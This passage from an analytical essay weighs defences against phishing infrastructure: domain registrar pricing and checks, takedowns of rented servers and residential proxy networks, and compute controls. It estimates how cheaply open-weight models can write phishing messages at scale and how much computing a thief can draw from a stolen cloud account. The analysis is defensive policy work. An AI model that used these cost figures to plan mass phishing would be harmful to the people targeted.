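Summaries often confuse the first two rows, which separate discounts from base price. The study's abstract attributes the 49% to a dollar off "registration fees", and a 2026 report from Interisle repeats it as an effect of price. Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, written by one of the researchers, distinguishes the two. By these estimates, a $3 discount goes with 3.3 times as many phishing domains, but a base price $3 lower goes with only 21% more. Discounts may matter more because they usually apply to the first year, and phishers rarely need a domain for longer. They may also just be a sign of a registrar that wants to grow quickly and asks customers few questions.

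The regression compares sellers with each other, so it can't show what would happen if one of them changed its terms. For example, phishers have no reason to avoid free certificates, so the result for that feature probably reflects something else about those registrars. The same could be true of automated access. The list of features also omits the total number of domains each pair sells. A discount that attracts customers of every kind will bring in more phishers even if their share of customers stays the same.

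A second model in the study compared the phishing domains with 15,400 harmless ones. Each dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3%, while restrictions lowered the odds by 19%. Base price made no clear difference. Discounts therefore seem to attract phishers only slightly more than other registrants, while restrictions seem to have a larger effect, deterring phishers more than others.

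ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns against reading the percentages as proof of cause and effect. It also notes that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both require identity checks, yet .dk has little abuse and .cn is among the most abused domain endings. How carefully the checks are done evidently matters.

Access to a registrar's programming interface may also matter less than it did in 2023. A registrar can close the interface to new customers, but an AI agent that can use a web browser can fill in the ordinary order form. The registrar would then need to limit how many domains a new customer can buy.

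### When .cn became expensive

The regression also can't show displacement, because it measures where phishers buy, not how much they would buy if every seller became stricter. An older case from China gives some idea of displacement.

For much of 2007 and 2008, a .cn domain cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in bulk. On 14 December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents and limited registrations by individuals. The lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) tracked what happened to the domains that spam advertised.

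Spammers stopped registering .cn domains almost at once. They used up their existing stock over the next six weeks, then switched to Russia's .ru within a single week in late January. New spam registrations in .ru reached the earlier .cn level, and total spam volume didn't change. Because price and paperwork changed together, nobody can tell which drove the spammers away. Liu and colleagues also studied an agreement by eNom, a large registrar, to remove illegal pharmacies' domains, and again found that the activity moved without shrinking appreciably.

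Spammers could leave .cn because .ru was still cheap and easy to register. A price rise across all domain endings would be harder to escape and would make fast removal more useful. If a phishing page earns $200 a day, the phisher recovers the price of a $2 domain in 14 minutes and that of a $10 domain in 72 minutes. The domains in *INFERMAL* lasted about an hour on average after they appeared on a blocklist. That is long enough to profit from a $2 domain, but a phisher with a $10 domain would also need income from before the blocklisting to break even.

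But honest customers, who far outnumber phishers, would pay the higher price too. A coordinated price rise is also unlikely, because ICANN's contracts cover endings such as .com and .top but not national ones such as .ru.

### What registrars earn from criminals

The domain business probably depends heavily on crime, though nobody knows exactly how much. Rose and Aaron (2026), in *Submission of Interisle research report*, counted 85 million new domains in 2025 under the endings ICANN's contracts cover. By May 2026, 8.5 million of them, or 10%, were on blocklists. They expect that number to reach 10.1 million by the end of 2026. They then add two thirds for related domains the blocklists missed, which brings their estimate to 16.8 million, or 20%.

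The two-thirds figure comes from an ICANN study of domains registered in batches. In their own search for related domains under three domain endings, Rose and Aaron found 38% to 63% more than the blocklists had. Those rates would put the total at 13.9 million to 16.5 million, or 16% to 19%.

In *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, published on CircleID, Christian Dawson, who heads a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objects to this way of counting. Blocklists include suspected scams and sites advertised in spam, which ICANN's rules don't always treat as abuse. A mail filter can also act on suspicion because its mistakes are easy to undo, while suspending a domain cuts off its owner's website and email together. He is right that a listing alone shouldn't be enough for a suspension, but his objection doesn't explain why 88% of new domains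 at the registrar NICENIC ended up on blocklists, compared with under 5% at GoDaddy, the largest registrar. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Dawson represents the industry, and Spamhaus and SURBL, which supply much of the blocklist data, sponsored the Interisle report.

Registrars have commercial reasons to accept such customers. Registries give registrars discounts or rebates for reaching sales targets, and registrars pass some of this on as a cheap first year, hoping that customers will renew at the full price. Criminals almost never renew, but their purchases still count towards the target. In November and December 2025 the Japanese registrar GMO, which was selling .bond domains for about $0.75, registered more than a million of them. One batch of 10,848 meaningless names, all of which later appeared on blocklists, was registered in a little over five hours. Of the .bond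 domains that came up for renewal in 2025, one in 200 were renewed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a registrar earns 50 cents on each domain and sells a million, 200,000 of them to criminals. A check that kept out every criminal would cost it $100,000 in lost profit. If the check also cost 20 cents per sale, that would add $200,000, leaving the registrar $300,000 better off without it. A charge of more than $1.50 for each malicious domain would make the check worth running and, like the British refund rules for banks, would let the registrar choose how to keep criminals out. The charge would need better evidence than a blocklist entry, for the reasons Dawson gives.

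A domain ending can grow without depending on criminals. The number of .xyz domains almost doubled in 2025, from 4.4 million to 8.7 million, and fewer than 4% of the new ones ended up on blocklists.

Even legal prohibitions have had limited effect. In May 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on FUNNULL, which provides hosting and domains for investment scams. Rose and Aaron found that FUNNULL registered thousands more .loan domains afterwards, many of them at American registrars. FUNNULL seems to have been responsible for most of the 76,892 .loan domains on blocklists, and registrars and the registry removed only about 7% of the blocklisted domains within a year.

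That is compatible with an average lifetime of about an hour because of how *INFERMAL* chose its domains. It excluded any domain that stayed up for more than a month, and none of the domains whose lifetimes it reports lasted longer than about 18 hours after being blocklisted. Its result on removal speed therefore compares fast registrars with slightly slower ones, and doesn't show whether phishers prefer a registrar that never removes anything.

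### Servers for rent

A domain has to point to a server, and attackers also use servers to send messages and log in to stolen accounts. They prefer not to use their own, which Donal Keating of Microsoft compared to bank robbers not using their own cars.

RedVDS rented out virtual computers, which behave like separate machines but share hardware in a data centre. A customer could use one for a fraud and then discard it. Prices started at $24 a month. Microsoft (2026) reports that in one month, more than 2,600 of these machines sent Microsoft's customers an average of a million phishing messages a day. At the lowest price, 2,600 machines cost $62,400 a month, or about 0.2 cents for each of the month's 30 million messages. That is about what it costs to have a commercial AI model write an email. The true cost per message was probably lower, because the machines also sent messages to people who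 weren't Microsoft customers.

In January 2026 Microsoft took legal action in the United States and Britain, seized the two domains that hosted RedVDS's shop and customer portal, and took the service offline with help from German and European police. It linked RedVDS to about $40 million in reported American losses since March 2025. But it hasn't published figures on what the customers did next or whether phishing fell.

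In September 2025 Microsoft seized 338 domains from RaccoonO365, which sold phishing tools. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Dismantles RedVDS Cybercrime Marketplace* (2026), Microsoft then saw phishing groups that had relied on RaccoonO365 move to RedVDS. If so, they may well have found another supplier after Microsoft dismantled RedVDS in January.

RedVDS owned no data centres and rented servers from five hosting companies in the United States, Canada, Britain, France and the Netherlands, according to ITPro. Each host knew RedVDS as its customer but not the criminals who used the machines, just as an AI company sees a reseller but not the reseller's buyers. Every RedVDS machine that Microsoft identified had the same computer name, while legitimate cloud companies give each machine a random one. This made the service easy to recognise, but a successor can easily randomise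 the names. Hosts would get more lasting protection by checking customers who rent servers in bulk and acting when many of those servers send spam.

### Borrowed home connections

Websites can recognise the internet addresses of data centres and treat them with suspicion. Residential proxy networks get around this by routing a customer's traffic through televisions, phones and streaming boxes in other people's homes. A login attempt by a criminal abroad then seems to come from an ordinary household. Some owners agree to share their connection for a small payment, but many don't know they are sharing it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that the tracking company Spur found proxy software in 42% of the apps available for LG televisions.

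Anyone who runs thousands of fake accounts needs such connections to keep platforms from linking the accounts, but the connections can be cheap to rent. At a hypothetical price of $3 per gigabyte, a registration that uses five megabytes would add 1.5 cents to the cost of an account.

In January 2026 Google moved against IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks. More than 550 threat groups had used its connections in a single week that month, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups* (2026). Google took down domains that controlled the devices and others that advertised the service (Fisher, 2026, *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network*). This removed millions of devices from the network, but CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* notes that part of IPIDEA's infrastructure kept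 working.

IPIDEA then rebuilt its service by buying capacity from competitors and reselling it, according to Google (2026). Benjamin Brundage of the tracking company Synthient told KrebsOnSecurity that a rival called NetNut also became much more popular. In July the FBI seized hundreds of domains linked to NetNut, which controlled at least two million devices.

Proxy networks recover easily because they share devices. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* reports that about nine in ten IPIDEA addresses also appeared in other providers' networks. IPinfo sells proxy detection, so it benefits if the problem looks large. But if its figure is roughly right, closing one network leaves most of its televisions and phones available through others.

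Layer3 Intel, which tracks proxy networks, tested this directly in *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026). It found that the number of addresses on NetNut fell by 99.9% in about 60 hours. Within two weeks, 79% of the addresses that NetNut had used in its last two days turned up on other networks. But when Layer3 ran the same test from a date in June, before the seizure, the figure was 86%. Most of the devices had been on several networks all along, so they hadn't moved in response to the takedown.

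Layer3 estimates that the seizure removed about 1.06 million addresses beyond normal turnover, or 3% of those NetNut had used in its final month. The number of devices may be different, since several homes can share an address and a provider can reassign it. Layer3 also accuses Google of choosing its targets to protect its search engine from automated copying, but the measurements don't show this.

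Defenders might achieve more by cutting off the supply of devices. Televisions and phones get most of their apps from a few stores, and LG, Samsung and Google could refuse apps that contain proxy software. Google already disables apps with NetNut's code on certified Android devices. Blocking apps wouldn't help with no-name streaming boxes that come with the software installed, so online shops would have to stop selling those.

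The threat of punishment may also work better on some proxy companies than on most criminals. NetNut belonged to Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed company whose shares lost about two thirds of their value in the week after the seizure. Other listed proxy companies now have a good reason to find out where their connections come from, though anonymous operators have much less to lose.

### What a million messages need

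An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately needs a graphics processor, the type of chip that does most of the arithmetic in AI. The amount of computing needed depends on the model's size and the length of the text. The following estimate uses round numbers for a small model.

1. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, or 16 billion operations.
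2. A short message needs about 500 tokens, including the instructions and some details about the recipient. That makes 8 trillion operations per message, or 8 × 10¹⁸ for a million messages.
3. A modern data-centre processor can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. Suppose it manages a tenth of that when writing text. The job then takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.
4. At a rent of $2 an hour, a million messages cost about $44.

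Even if this estimate is ten times too low, each message costs less than a twentieth of a cent. On a home computer whose graphics card is a tenth as fast, the job takes a little over nine days and uses about $13 of electricity. The cheapest models run on ordinary laptops, as Rescorla (2026) notes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*.

Making computing more expensive would therefore hardly affect mass messaging. If each account sends 100 messages before a ban and needs an American phone verification at 26 cents, a million messages require $2,600 in verifications. Doubling the $44 for computing raises the total by less than 2%.

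Long agent runs need much more computing power than short messages. The working Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues produced cost roughly $1,000 each. At $2 an hour, $1,000 rents a processor for 500 hours, long enough to write more than 22 million short messages. The strongest open models are also too large for one processor, so the attacker has to rent several and run them together.

If an attacker wants to search 1,000 programs for flaws and each search also costs $1,000, the whole project costs $1 million. It takes 500,000 processor-hours, which is 57 years on one processor or three weeks on 1,000. A criminal can easily hide one gaming computer at home, but suddenly renting 1,000 data-centre processors is likely to attract attention. Controls on computing could therefore limit how many programs an attacker searches, but they would do much less to protect a particular program the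 attacker has chosen in advance.

### Why control over training doesn't reach small models

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued for using computing power as a point of control. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical goods, so a seller can withhold them and a regulator can count them. Only a handful of companies can design and manufacture the most advanced ones. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them.

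Most AI developers rent at least some of their chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud companies could therefore verify who their largest customers are, keep records and cut off those who break the rules. The companies can do much of this without reading a customer's data, because their billing records already show how many chips the customer used and for how long.

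This argument is strong when applied to training. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model, which is 12.5 million times as much computing as the million messages need. One processor running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 7,900 years to do that many operations. To finish in a little over three months, a developer needs about 30,000 processors with very fast connections between them, which usually means putting them in the same place.

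None of this holds for somebody who runs a small existing model. A developer may spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but if the model's weights are open, anyone can copy it for free. The attacker then needs one processor for a day. Millions of gamers, students and small businesses own or rent similar hardware, so neither the purchase nor the electricity bill looks unusual. Sastry and colleagues recognise this limit and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. Rescorla likewise thinks it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, and recommends that policy focus on the consequences.

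Control over chips can still hinder attackers indirectly if it slows the training of the next open-weight model, because they then have to use an older one for longer. This would mainly affect long cyberattacks, since existing models are good enough for propaganda and ordinary phishing.

### Customer checks and stolen cloud accounts

Cloud companies could verify only their larger customers, to avoid asking every student for a passport. A check on anyone who used more than 10,000 processor-hours a month would catch the search of 1,000 programs if the attacker did all of it with one company. But a customer just below that limit could still write about 450 million messages in a month, or carry out 20 attacks like the Firefox one.

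The large search is also easy to divide, because each program is a separate job. The attacker could rent ten processors from each of 100 cloud companies, and no company would see anything unusual. A developer can't easily split a training run this way, because the processors have to exchange results constantly. To catch the divided search, cloud companies would have to compare customer records, which would be unpopular with honest businesses that don't want competitors to know how much computing they buy.

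American rules have concentrated on foreign customers and large training runs. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The reporting duty relied on the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks relied on a separate order from January 2021. Even if adopted in full, the proposal wouldn't have covered an attacker who posed as an American customer, and its reporting duty wouldn't have applied to one who ran a finished model. US export controls on chips address a different problem, mainly China's access to advanced computing.

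An attacker can also avoid the check and the bill by breaking into someone else's cloud account. The owner has already passed any identity check and may have a long record of paying on time. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described intruders who used stolen cloud logins to run AI models, and estimated that the owner's bill could exceed $46,000 a day. The unauthorised AI bill that Kirk reported was nearly $1 million, about what the search of 1,000 programs would cost.

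Raising the price of computing doesn't deter a thief who never sees the invoice. What the thief can take depends on two other things:

stolen processor-hours = number of processors the account can use × hours until somebody notices

If a stolen account can use eight processors and the owner notices after three days, the thief gets 576 processor-hours, enough for about 26 million messages or one Firefox-style attack. A spending alert that stops the theft after six hours cuts this to 48 processor-hours, which is still enough for two million messages but less than a tenth of what the Firefox attack needs.
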